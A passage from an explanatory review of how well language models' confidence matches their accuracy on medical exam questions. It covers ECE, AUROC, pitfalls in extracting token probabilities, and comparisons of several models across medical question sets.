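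Repeated runs can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned the wrong treatment for a disease, all 20 runs may recommend it, and agreement will then be 1. The four models' answers were highly consistent, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.73 and 0.80, where 1 means that all runs agree. Taking the majority answer didn't improve Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy: its first answers were right in 70 cases and its majority answers in 68. Han and colleagues suggest this may be partly because its errors were consistent across runs.

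Sampling is also slow and expensive. One GPT-5 reply took 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens on average, while 20 replies took 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens. Generating the replies at the same time would be faster but cost the same. Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable results.

Measuring agreement between free-text answers also requires a way to decide whether two replies match. Earlier work with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 tested two methods on open-ended patient cases, with 15 runs each. When GPT-4 counted the matching replies, agreement was fairly well calibrated. When a program measured how similar the replies were in meaning, agreement ranked answers somewhat better but was poorly calibrated, because almost all similarity scores fell between 0.8 and 1. Sample agreement generally ranked answers better than the other signals. Token probability had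 clearly beaten stated confidence on option letters, but it did worse than stated confidence for GPT-4 and Llama 3 when the answers were whole phrases.

### Extraction can also make a model look underconfident

A model's probabilities cover its whole vocabulary, not just the option letters. The letters' probabilities therefore sum to at most 1, and the rest goes to other text. Some of it may go to the same letters in another form, because many models have separate tokens for "B" and for "B" with a space in front. Suppose that a prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model has these probabilities for its next token:

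| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| B with a space | 0.75 |
| A, C or D with a space | 0.15 |
| B without a space | 0.03 |
| A, C or D without a space | 0.04 |
| Anything else | 0.03 |

A researcher who looks up B without the space finds a confidence of 0.03. Rescaling the values for the four letters without spaces so they sum to 1 gives 0.03 / 0.07 = 0.43. Using the letters with spaces gives 0.75, or 0.83 after rescaling. B ranks first in every case, but the model's confidence in it ranges from 0.03 to 0.83 depending on the method.

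*A Closer Look at Tokenization* tested 15 models on MMLU to measure the effect of the space before the answer. Published work is split between putting this space at the end of the prompt and making it part of the answer token. Making it part of the answer token raised accuracy for all 15 models and lowered the ECE for most of them. The ECE of the base version of Gemma 3 4B fell from 0.074 to 0.017. The post-trained version stayed at 0.20, so the placement of the space doesn't explain the overconfidence that appears after post-training.

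Faulty extraction may also explain some very low probabilities for Llama 3.1. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested whether giving models relevant documents makes them more confident. Without documents, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B got 59.0% of 2,206 MedMCQA questions right. The probability of its chosen letter averaged 0.42 when it was right and 0.35 when it was wrong, so its mean confidence was about 0.39, which is 0.20 below its accuracy. The published ECE is also 0.20, so practically all of the calibration error is underconfidence.

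The researchers had already rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1 over the options, so the figures can't show how much probability went to other tokens. They also compressed the 70B model to 4 bits per parameter, which may have affected its probabilities. But other results from the same study suggest that something was wrong with the prompt or the extraction:

- With documents, the 70B model's accuracy on MedMCQA fell to about 21%, whether or not the documents contained the answer.
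- The 8B model got 22.2% right on MedMCQA without documents, which is below chance. The same base model scored above 60% on MMLU.
- On PubMedQA without documents, the 8B model got exactly 11.0% right, the score for answering "maybe" every time.

Ozaki and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may follow their instructions too strictly to use the documents. That might explain why the documents didn't help, but it doesn't explain a score below chance without them.

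A failed measurement can also look like good calibration, as it did for the 8B model on MedMCQA. The model's average confidence was about 0.27 and its accuracy 0.22, both close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. The published ECE is only 0.03, though the gap between the two averages suggests it should be at least 0.05. On PubMedQA, which has three options, the model looked overconfident, with an average confidence of about 0.36 and an ECE of 0.24.

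Using the same extraction rule for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Post-training changes how a model formats its replies, so a rule that suits one version may miss some of the probability another version assigns to its answer. This is a possible alternative explanation for why Llama 3.1 70B was underconfident on the Finnish health records and LLaMA-3.3-70B was not.

### What a paper needs to report

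An ECE is interpretable only if readers can tell how the researchers obtained the confidence and which answers they scored. The details depend on the signal:

- **Stated confidence:** the exact prompt and scale, whether the model rated one answer or divided 100% among the options, and whether it gave the rating together with the answer or afterwards. Some prompts lower stated confidence considerably.
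- **Token probability:** which tokens count, how the researchers treated spaces, whether the model reasoned first, and whether they rescaled the probabilities. If they did, they should also give the total probability of the options before rescaling. A total of 0.07 would reveal the fault in the invented example immediately.
- **Sample agreement:** the number of runs, the temperature, the rule for deciding that two answers match, and the formula that turns the runs into a number.

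Every paper should also state which answer each confidence score belongs to. Han and colleagues scored the first rating against the first answer and agreement against the majority answer, so the two ECEs for one model are calculated on slightly different sets of answers. Papers should report the number of questions, bins, and replies without a usable answer or rating.

Papers should report accuracy and mean confidence alongside every ECE. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE of 0.20 would look like ordinary overconfidence if Ozaki and colleagues had not also published the model's accuracy and average probabilities.

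## Why confidence stays high when medical questions get harder

Accuracy usually falls as questions get harder, so a calibrated model has to become less confident. Many models don't, possibly because their confidence depends on how familiar a question looks. Hard and easy exam questions look much the same. Both give a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and the model has to pick a diagnosis or a treatment. If confidence follows this familiar form instead of the chance of error, it will stay level while accuracy drops.

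### What level confidence does to the figures

Take an invented model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.86. It answers 400 questions, which fall into four equal groups by difficulty.

| Group | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.95 | 0.86 | −0.09 |
| Fairly easy | 0.85 | 0.86 | +0.01 |
| Fairly hard | 0.65 | 0.86 | +0.21 |
| Hardest | 0.45 | 0.86 | +0.41 |

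All the answers fall in one confidence bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.86 − 0.725 = 0.135. ECE doesn't show that the gap is three times as large on the hardest questions, because it groups answers by confidence, not difficulty.

The AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence. If the model instead used each group's accuracy as its confidence, the ECE would be zero and the AUROC would be 0.77. A model could therefore separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well just by giving harder questions lower confidence.

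### Flat confidence on a gastroenterology exam

Naderi and colleagues tested 48 models on 300 gastroenterology questions that gastroenterologists and trainees have also answered. The share of these people who got a question right is a good measure of its difficulty. That share averaged 74.5%, and in a supplement to a later version of the study, Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues report that it ranged from 13% on the hardest question to 99% on the easiest. All but three of the questions describe a patient's case, so hard and easy questions have much the same form.

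The researchers plotted accuracy and stated confidence against question difficulty for the three models with the best Brier scores (o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) and the three with the worst (small versions of Llama 2, Phi-3.5 and Mistral, going by the published scores). In all six, accuracy fell as the questions got harder, but confidence stayed roughly level. GPT-4o's mean confidence was 0.15 above its accuracy over the whole exam, so the gap must have been larger on the hard questions.

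Confidence also stayed level across short and long questions, which was reasonable because accuracy hardly changed with length either.

The later version, *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence*, concludes that models remained highly certain regardless of difficulty. The original curves, which are smoothed, support this for six of the 48 models. The hardest 75 questions, a quarter of the exam, are spread over more than half of the difficulty range, so each 5-point bin at that end has about seven questions. This makes the exact shape of the accuracy curve there uncertain, but the general pattern fits the rest of the study, in which no model's AUROC exceeded 0.63.

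### Newer models have less room for a gap

All the models in the gastroenterology study date from 2024 or earlier. More recent models lose much less accuracy on hard questions. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four 2025 models on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical exams of 2019 and 2025.

| Model | Easy | Moderate | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 96.4% | 92.5% |
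| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Grok-4 | 98.2% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 87.2% |

Even if these models were completely certain of every answer, their confidence on the difficult questions would exceed their accuracy by only 0.07 to 0.13.

Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, found a similar decline on 702 orthopaedic questions. OpenAI's o3 got about 98% right at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 86% at the hardest. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.181, which the researchers describe as moderate miscalibration. Because o3 got only 6.4% of the questions wrong, overconfidence can explain at most about 0.064 of the ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. Its mean confidence was therefore no higher than about 0.88. If its confidence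 was the same at every difficulty level, it was close to or below its accuracy on the hardest questions.

The same study suggests caution in using human results to judge how hard a question is for a model. The correlation between the share of people who answered a question correctly and whether a model did was only 0.24 to 0.33. It was lowest for o3, and the researchers infer that o3's advantage lies in the questions people find hardest. The correlation may also be low because o3 made so few errors that its results varied little.

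Neither study reports confidence by difficulty, so they can't show whether newer models' confidence still stays the same as questions get harder. The closest evidence is from *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, which asked six recent models 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. Mean expected calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin questions, where the models were most accurate, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where they were overconfident and least accurate. Confidence that stays the same on harder questions would produce this pattern, but the study did not control for question difficulty or style, which may differ between specialties.

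### Questions that defeat the habitual answer

A direct test of the explanation needs questions whose familiar form leads to the wrong answer. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 of them and named the set mARC-QA. They drew on the *Einstellung* effect, a term from psychology for people's tendency to stick to a habitual method when a problem calls for another. Each question uses at least one of three designs:

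- **A familiar cue with a fact that overrides it.** A patient on blood thinners suggests a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain, so a bleed there is impossible.
- **Missing information.** The usual treatment looks plausible, but the case doesn't yet justify it. In 53 of the 100 questions, one of the options is to seek more information.
- **A threshold that doesn't apply.** A test result lies near a familiar cutoff for treatment, but the context means that the usual cutoff is wrong for this patient.

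The questions require only knowledge that medical schools teach widely. Three physicians voted on whether each question was reasonable for a new graduate, and the researchers kept those that a majority approved. This is a better rule than keeping the questions that models fail, which would make even a calibrated model look overconfident.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%), and o1 (48%). Most of the others scored below 50%, and several were near or below the 20% expected from guessing. In one case about measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb, o1 proposed repeating the measurement on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

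The researchers measured confidence by running each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, and computing the agreement and entropy of the answers. The four best models were overconfident on both measures. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were more overconfident and less accurate. Brier scores were also much worse than on 254 ordinary clinical questions from MMLU-Pro, though lower accuracy explains part of the difference. The method probably inflated confidence too, because the researchers set the temperature to 0 for every model that allowed it, and at that setting a trivial change of age is unlikely to change the answer.

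The researchers also analyzed the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 answered nine of these correctly in at least 11 of the 15 runs, and eight correctly in at most four runs. Kim and colleagues call the eight "confidently incorrect", but a model that is right in four runs may have spread its other 11 answers over several wrong options. They also argue that faulty questions would have produced more indecisive results. This argument holds for ambiguous questions but not for questions with a wrong answer key, which would make a consistently correct model look confidently wrong.

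Physicians averaged 36% on these 20 questions and 73% on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the 20, and its overall score implies about 52% on the rest. The questions that were hard for physicians were apparently no harder for the model than the others, although the margin of error is wide with only 20 questions. A model's confidence should be lower on questions that are hard for the model, which may not be the ones that are hard for physicians.

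The study shows that models can be overconfident when a familiar pattern misleads them, but it doesn't prove that the pattern caused the errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that physicians checked the content of the questions but not whether they measure the *Einstellung* effect. The models tested date from around the end of 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### Atypical patients: an early test

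An older study tried to use familiarity to correct confidence. Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. In the more successful of two versions, the model rated how typical the scenario was, from 0 for highly atypical to 1 for typical, and the researchers computed

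new confidence = stated confidence × exp(typicality − 1).

The formula can never raise confidence. A rating of 1 leaves it unchanged, 0.5 multiplies it by 0.61, and 0 multiplies it by 0.37.

ECE fell in all 12 combinations of model and question set, including from 0.351 to 0.084 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MedQA. But AUROC also fell in 9 of the 12, so the typicality ratings mostly lowered the confidence scores without helping to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The other version, which rated each symptom separately, raised AUROC in 8 of the 12 but improved calibration less.

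If models stay confident on unusual cases but get more of them wrong, the gap between confidence and accuracy should be widest on the cases they rate as atypical. Qin and colleagues found no consistent link between typicality and either accuracy or expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is only weak evidence against a simple familiarity explanation, because the models produced the typicality ratings, which may have been poor. An unusual patient can also appear in a standard exam question.

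### Did the models memorise the exams?

Exam questions circulate online for years, so models may be confident because they saw the same questions in training, perhaps with a wrong answer or one they only partly learned. If so, they should be less confident on an exam written after they were trained.

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* tested this on the MIR, the exam that doctors in Spain take to enter specialty training. It compared 1,358 questions from the 2018 to 2024 exams with 194 from the 2025 exam, which took place in January 2026, after all four models had been released. The models answered directly in Spanish, and their confidence was the probability of the chosen option's number, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. Each cell in the table gives the value for the older exams first and the 2025 exam second.

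| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.756 to 0.768 | 0.988 to 0.990 | 0.234 to 0.222 | 0.792 to 0.854 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.729 to 0.778 | 0.941 to 0.941 | 0.214 to 0.163 | 0.799 to 0.812 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.752 to 0.789 | 0.972 to 0.975 | 0.221 to 0.186 | 0.790 to 0.866 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.616 to 0.655 | 0.913 to 0.915 | 0.297 to 0.261 | 0.748 to 0.830 |

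The models were slightly more accurate on the exam they could not have seen, but their mean confidence changed by at most 0.003, so they were slightly better calibrated. Each model's expected calibration error fell by the same amount as its accuracy rose, to within 0.003, as expected if confidence doesn't change with accuracy.

The researchers found no sign of memorisation, but they note that a single new exam can't separate the effect of easier questions from the effect of less memorisation. An easier exam could have raised confidence by as much as the lack of memorised answers lowered it. The two effects are unlikely to have cancelled almost exactly in all four models, so memorising particular questions is probably not the main cause of their high confidence. The models may still be responding to familiar *kinds* of question, because the new exam had the usual form.

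These option probabilities were far too high. They fell on many of the questions that a model found hard, but not nearly far enough. On the tenth of its answers with the lowest confidence, each model was right 30% to 45% of the time, compared with 62% to 76% overall. In almost every bin below a confidence of 0.9, fewer than half of the answers were right.

Even those weak answers were worth giving. The MIR deducts a third of a mark for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%. The researchers estimated that chance from each model's record on the other seven exams, and the estimates never justified leaving a question blank.

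### Whether medical fine-tuning helps

MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B differ only in medical training, so comparing them shows the effect of that training. Over all eight exams, MedGemma's accuracy was 2.3 points lower than Gemma's, and its mean confidence was 4.7 points lower. About half of the drop in confidence therefore matched the drop in accuracy, and ECE improved by only 0.026. The two models' AUROCs differed by 0.002, well within the margin of error. On the 2025 exam, the models were about equally accurate, and MedGemma's ECE was 0.059 lower.

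Medical training lowered the model's confidence overall, but did not make that confidence better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. The reduction can also go too far, as it did on the Finnish health records, where MedGemma 27B was underconfident. According to the published figures, its mean confidence there was at least 0.15 below that of ordinary Gemma.

This is one pair of models, and the Spanish questions may not suit MedGemma's training. Other medical models have done much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Medalpaca and two versions of Meditron scored close to 0% on mARC-QA, which Kim and colleagues attribute to tangential reasoning. Scores that far below chance suggest the models often failed to choose an option at all.

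### What might cause it inside the model

In the gastroenterology curves, stated confidence stayed level as accuracy fell. The familiar form of the questions may be the cause, but this is an inference, and none of these studies examined the models' internal activity to test it.

Two other results fit this inference. Removing the right option from a question leaves its form intact, and doing so lowered GPT-5's mean confidence only from 0.81 to 0.69. In the MIR study, models also had to give a reason for rejecting each wrong option. Depending on the model, at least one of these reasons was wrong on 13% to 38% of correctly answered questions, yet confidence was no lower on those questions than on the ones where every reason was sound. This second result is tentative because the option probabilities came from a separate run without written reasons, and the reasons were judged by a compressed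 LLaMA-3.3-70B whose verdicts no physician had checked.

Simpler causes could also keep confidence level as questions get harder. Stated ratings cluster at a few high values, and Bentegeac and colleagues found that smaller models' ratings stay high whether or not the answer is right. A model that has learned to write "85" or "90" whenever someone asks for its confidence would do so for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Post-training can have a similar effect on option probabilities by pushing the chosen option's probability towards 1 on every question, which leaves little difference between easy and hard ones.

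An experiment could separate these causes by varying the style and difficulty of the questions independently. Researchers could rewrite the same cases in an unfamiliar style, for example as a relative's rambling account, without changing the medical facts. If accuracy held steady and confidence fell, familiarity would be the likely cause. If confidence stayed the same across every style and level of difficulty, a general tendency to give high ratings would be the better explanation.

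## How to read a high calibration error when AUROC is also high

On the Spanish residency exam, Gemma 3 27B had both a high expected calibration error (ECE) and an AUROC of about 0.8. These results are compatible because the model's confidence scores ranked its answers fairly well but were far too high.

### One ranking on two scales

Take 1,000 invented answers in two groups of 500.

| Group | Confidence | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
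|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.98 | 475 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Lower | 0.85 | 125 | 375 | 0.25 |

Overall accuracy is (475 + 125) / 1,000 = 0.60. Each group falls in its own confidence bin and holds half of the answers, so

ECE = 0.5 × |0.95 − 0.98| + 0.5 × |0.25 − 0.85| = 0.015 + 0.300 = 0.315.

Nearly all of the error comes from the lower group.

For the AUROC, the 600 right and 400 wrong answers form 240,000 pairs:

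- In 475 × 375 = 178,125 pairs, the right answer is in the upper group and the wrong one in the lower group, so the right answer has the higher confidence.
- In 475 × 25 + 125 × 375 = 58,750 pairs, both answers are in the same group and tie.
- In 125 × 25 = 3,125 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence.

Counting each tie as half gives (178,125 + 29,375) / 240,000, or about 0.865.

Relabelling the groups with their true accuracies changes 0.98 to 0.95 and 0.85 to 0.25, which reduces the ECE to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.865 because it depends only on the order of the answers, which has not changed. Any relabelling that keeps the order and creates no new ties leaves the AUROC unchanged.

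The change matters to anyone who uses the confidence scores to make decisions. Suppose a clinic accepts every answer with a confidence above 0.8. With the original labels it accepts all 1,000 answers, 40% of which are wrong. With the new labels it accepts 500, 5% of which are wrong.

Relabelling adds no information about individual answers. The clinic could have accepted the same 500 answers by keeping the original labels and raising its cutoff to 0.9. Either way, someone has to test the model on questions with known answers to discover that answers labelled 0.85 are correct only 25% of the time.

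The value of a good ranking also depends on the penalty for errors. The Spanish exam deducts a third of a mark for each wrong answer, so submitting all 1,000 answers would earn 600 − 400/3, or about 467 marks, and submitting only the upper group would earn 475 − 25/3, also about 467. With a four-mark penalty, the totals would be −1,000 and 375. The exam's penalty is so low that none of the four models in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* could gain by leaving questions blank, even though their rankings were informative.

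### When there is no ranking to rescue

The same ECE can arise when confidence says nothing about which answers are right. Keep the original confidences of 0.98 and 0.85, but let each group contain 300 right and 200 wrong answers. Overall accuracy is still 0.60, and

ECE = 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.98| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.85| = 0.190 + 0.125 = 0.315.

The AUROC is now exactly 0.5. The only accurate label for both groups is 0.60. Using it brings the ECE to zero, but every answer then has the same label, so the labels can't be used to rank the answers.

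| | ECE, original labels | ECE, relabelled | AUROC, original labels | Wrong among the 500 most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 95% and 25% right | 0.315 | 0 | 0.865 | 5% |
| Both groups 60% right | 0.315 | 0 | 0.5 | 40% |

When ECE and AUROC are both high, the model's confidence scores rank its answers usefully, but their values don't match how often the answers are correct. If AUROC is near 0.5, the scores barely separate correct answers from wrong ones. Recalibrating them can still show users how often the model is wrong overall, which is useful if they had believed its stated confidence of 0.98, but it can't show them which answers to check.

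### Which case the medical studies fall into

Token probabilities on exam questions usually rank answers well despite high calibration error, while stated confidence in models from 2024 and earlier usually ranks them poorly. Bentegeac and colleagues found this difference when they measured both signals on the same answers. The confidence ratings that Naderi and colleagues collected in gastroenterology also ranked answers poorly.

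The next table lists individual results from the earlier sections in order of AUROC. The Spanish figures are for the 2018 to 2024 exams.

| Study | Model | Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Stated | 0.208 | 0.532 |
| Naderi and colleagues | LLaMA-3.3-70B | Stated | 0.199 | 0.563 |
| Han and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Stated | 0.340 | 0.706 |
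| *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* | Qwen3 8B | Token probability | 0.297 | 0.748 |
| *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* | Gemma 3 27B | Token probability | 0.234 | 0.792 |

Gemini 3 Pro and LLaMA-3.3-70B have the two lowest calibration errors in the table, yet their confidence is the least useful for finding mistakes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet has the highest calibration error, but its confidence separates correct answers from mistakes better than theirs does. It is also an exception to the pattern for stated confidence, although its AUROC is based on only 94 cases.

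The first case is also common outside medicine. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found strong discrimination together with high ECE across several model families. Confidence fell towards zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one once accuracy passed a certain level, so it rose and fell with accuracy but exaggerated the differences.

Models that reason at length may fall into the second case on medical questions. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared several ways to measure such models' confidence and found MedMCQA exceptionally hard. Nearly every method produced a flat reliability curve on it, meaning accuracy hardly rose with confidence. The same methods produced better-aligned curves on MMLU-Pro, so they can't be the only cause.

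Accuracy is a poor guide to which case applies. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) compared a new method with four existing ones. The most accurate existing method was right 76.7% of the time, but its uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only 0.584 for detecting its errors.

### Jev and GPT-6 Sol at equal coverage

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested whether better calibration lets users accept more answers. It compared Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Jev generates no text. The user supplies a case and a list of options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. TypeSafe AI trained it specifically to make those probabilities match how often the options are correct. GPT-6 Sol was prompted to state a probability for every option.

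The results come from three large question sets: MetaMedQA, the PubMedQA test questions and DiagnosisArena. MetaMedQA has 1,373 exam questions, with "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" as extra options. Some of its questions were altered so that no medical option is right. DiagnosisArena has 915 difficult published cases. GPT-6 Sol ran at its default reasoning level. The last two columns of the table show what happens if a user accepts only answers with a probability of at least 0.9.

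| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | Jev | 0.748 | 0.811 | 0.063 | 0.845 | 52.9% | 6.6% |
| MetaMedQA | GPT-6 Sol | 0.827 | 0.973 | 0.146 | 0.801 | 93.2% | 14.1% |
| PubMedQA | Jev | 0.784 | 0.920 | 0.141 | 0.766 | 76.8% | 12.2% |
| PubMedQA | GPT-6 Sol | 0.782 | 0.923 | 0.141 | 0.732 | 74.2% | 14.0% |
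| DiagnosisArena | Jev | 0.598 | 0.699 | 0.105 | 0.645 | 17.3% | 24.1% |
| DiagnosisArena | GPT-6 Sol | 0.824 | 0.908 | 0.084 | 0.768 | 71.1% | 8.9% |

On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol's probabilities were usable for ranking its answers but did not match how often those answers were right. Answers it gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only 41.1% of the time. Jev had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than GPT-6 Sol, and a user with a fixed cutoff of 0.9 would have accepted fewer than half as many errors per 100 answers from Jev.

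The advantage disappears when each model has its own cutoff. Jev was right on 93.9% of its most confident answers at 49.7% coverage, and GPT-6 Sol was right on 94.2% at 52.8% coverage. A user could therefore get the same reliability from GPT-6 Sol by setting a cutoff well above 0.9.

GPT-6 Sol could match Jev with a lower AUROC because it was more accurate to begin with. The area under the risk–coverage curve, which also depends on accuracy, was 0.087 for Jev and a better 0.070 for GPT-6 Sol. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* removes the effect of accuracy by subtracting the area that a perfect ranking would have with the same number of errors. For an error rate e, that area is approximately

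e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e).

On MetaMedQA, this gives 0.035 for Jev and 0.016 for GPT-6 Sol, which leaves 0.052 and 0.054 respectively. By this measure the two rankings were about equally good, and GPT-6 Sol's overall advantage came from making fewer errors.

GPT-6 Sol's overconfidence on MetaMedQA came mostly from the 277 questions on which every medical option was wrong, so the result is limited evidence about ordinary exam questions. On the other 1,096 questions, GPT-6 Sol was right 94.6% of the time, so its confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 0.054 on average. Those questions account for at most 0.043 of the overall gap of 0.146 between confidence and accuracy. When "I don't know" was the correct answer, GPT-6 Sol chose it only 8.6% of the time.

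On DiagnosisArena, relying on ECE would mislead a buyer in a different way. The models' ECEs were close enough that the difference could be chance, but Jev's confidence scores were much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Even among the sixth of its answers with the highest confidence, about one in four was wrong, and no confidence cutoff could fix that. The test may have been unusually hard for either model, since its designers removed cases that language models solved easily and based the wrong options on reasoning models' errors.

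GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities had AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.80, well above those of most older models. In a side test without reasoning, its stated probabilities also had higher AUROCs than its token probabilities, with 0.728 versus 0.670 on DiagnosisArena and 0.786 versus 0.560 on PubMedQA.

The PubMedQA comparison was probably unfair to token probability. For 461 of the 500 answers, OpenAI's service returned the probability of only one option. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho set the missing probabilities to zero and rescaled each answer's probabilities to sum to 1, which would give all 461 answers a confidence of exactly 1. With that many ties and 117 errors, the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.67, however informative the full probabilities were. Ties were less common on DiagnosisArena, so the result there is harder to dismiss.

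Each model answered each question once, with a single prompt that the researchers had not tuned. Jev's probabilities come directly from the model, while GPT-6 Sol's are numbers it wrote on request, so the researchers treat the differences as being between the two products as sold.

### What ECE can miss

Opposite errors can cancel when they fall in the same bin. If we relabel the invented groups once more, with confidence 0.65 for the upper group and 0.61 for the lower, ten bins of equal width put both groups in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where mean confidence is 0.63 and accuracy is 0.60. The ECE is only 0.03, but the upper group is underconfident by 0.30 and the lower group is overconfident by 0.36. With a bin for each group, the ECE would be 0.33. The AUROC is 0.865 either way, and here that high value is a sign that the low ECE understates the miscalibration.

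A model can be underconfident overall but overconfident on one type of case, so researchers should also compare confidence with accuracy within each type. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a small study of dementia cases, gives an example. The model was right every time under most conditions, with a mean confidence of 75% to 85%, so it was underconfident overall. But when moderate Alzheimer-type disease was presented with conflicting information that pointed to depression, the model got four of nine answers right with a mean confidence of 72.8%. Its five wrong answers had a mean confidence of 70.0%, close to the confidence it gave correct answers elsewhere, so a wide enough confidence bin would group them with those correct answers. Nine answers are far too few to estimate an error rate for such cases.

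Measured ECE also depends on sample size. The groups labelled 0.95 and 0.25 are perfectly calibrated by design, but a random sample from them will rarely be exactly 95% and 25% right. The measured ECE would average about 0.09 with ten answers from each group and about 0.01 with 500 from each. Because ECE uses absolute values, chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel out, so small studies overstate the ECE of a well-calibrated model.

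The choice of bins often matters less than these examples suggest. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho recalculated their figures with 15 bins, 20 bins, and ten bins of equal size, and no ECE changed by more than 0.005. But finer bins can't separate answers that a model gives the same confidence, even when their true chances of being right differ widely.

### What AUROC can miss

A high AUROC does not determine how often a model is wrong above a given probability cutoff. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 products that, like Jev, choose from a list and return a probability for each option. In October 2026, each product answered the 1,273 MedQA test questions. AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.901, so every model's probabilities helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.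 But among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the models' error rates ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%.

The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Answers at 0.90 or above | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 88.3% | 0.901 | 877 | 1.7% |
| Clef | 84.8% | 0.865 | 832 | 3.4% |
| Mercury Decide | 85.2% | 0.865 | 1,042 | 7.4% |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 0.811 | 1,017 | 10.8% |
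| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 0.791 | 752 | 12.8% |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 0.784 | 199 | 3.0% |

Clef and Mercury Decide had the same AUROC and almost the same accuracy, but a cutoff of 0.90 let through more than twice the share of errors from Mercury Decide as from Clef. Mercury Decide gave high probabilities to more of its answers, so the same cutoff included answers lower in its ranking. Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 models and had a lower AUROC than Solar Decide, but its answers above 0.90 were much safer than Solar Decide's because it had so few of them.

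These differences come from calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure. Jev's answers with a probability of 0.90 or above averaged 0.982 and were right 98.3% of the time. Solar Decide's averaged nearly the same, 0.979, but were right only 89.2% of the time. Freyer and colleagues conclude that applying the same threshold to different models doesn't give them the same error rate.

A confidence cutoff that is safe on one set of questions may not be safe on another, even for the same model. Across the two studies, Jev's error rate on answers with confidence above 0.90 was 1.7% on MedQA, 6.6% on MetaMedQA, 12.2% on PubMedQA and 24.1% on DiagnosisArena. A hospital that chose its cutoff from the MedQA result and then used Jev on difficult diagnoses would accept about 14 times as many errors per 100 accepted answers as it expected.

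Some models also give a different probability when asked the same question again, though four of the 13 returned identical probabilities every time. Over three runs, Jev chose the same option for 98.1% of the questions but gave the chosen option an identical probability in all three runs for only 45.1%. The changes were small, averaging about 0.015 between two runs. They matter mainly near the cutoff, where an answer at 0.89 goes to a doctor for review and the same answer at 0.91 does not.

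The study measured confidence only for the decision models, not for the 15 set-ups of ordinary language models in the same comparison, most of which were more accurate.

### A score that counts the cost of confident errors

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) from Wu and colleagues puts scale and ranking into one number. An answer with confidence s scores

- s if it is right
- s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

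and BAS is the average over all answers. The best possible value is 1, and there is no lower limit.

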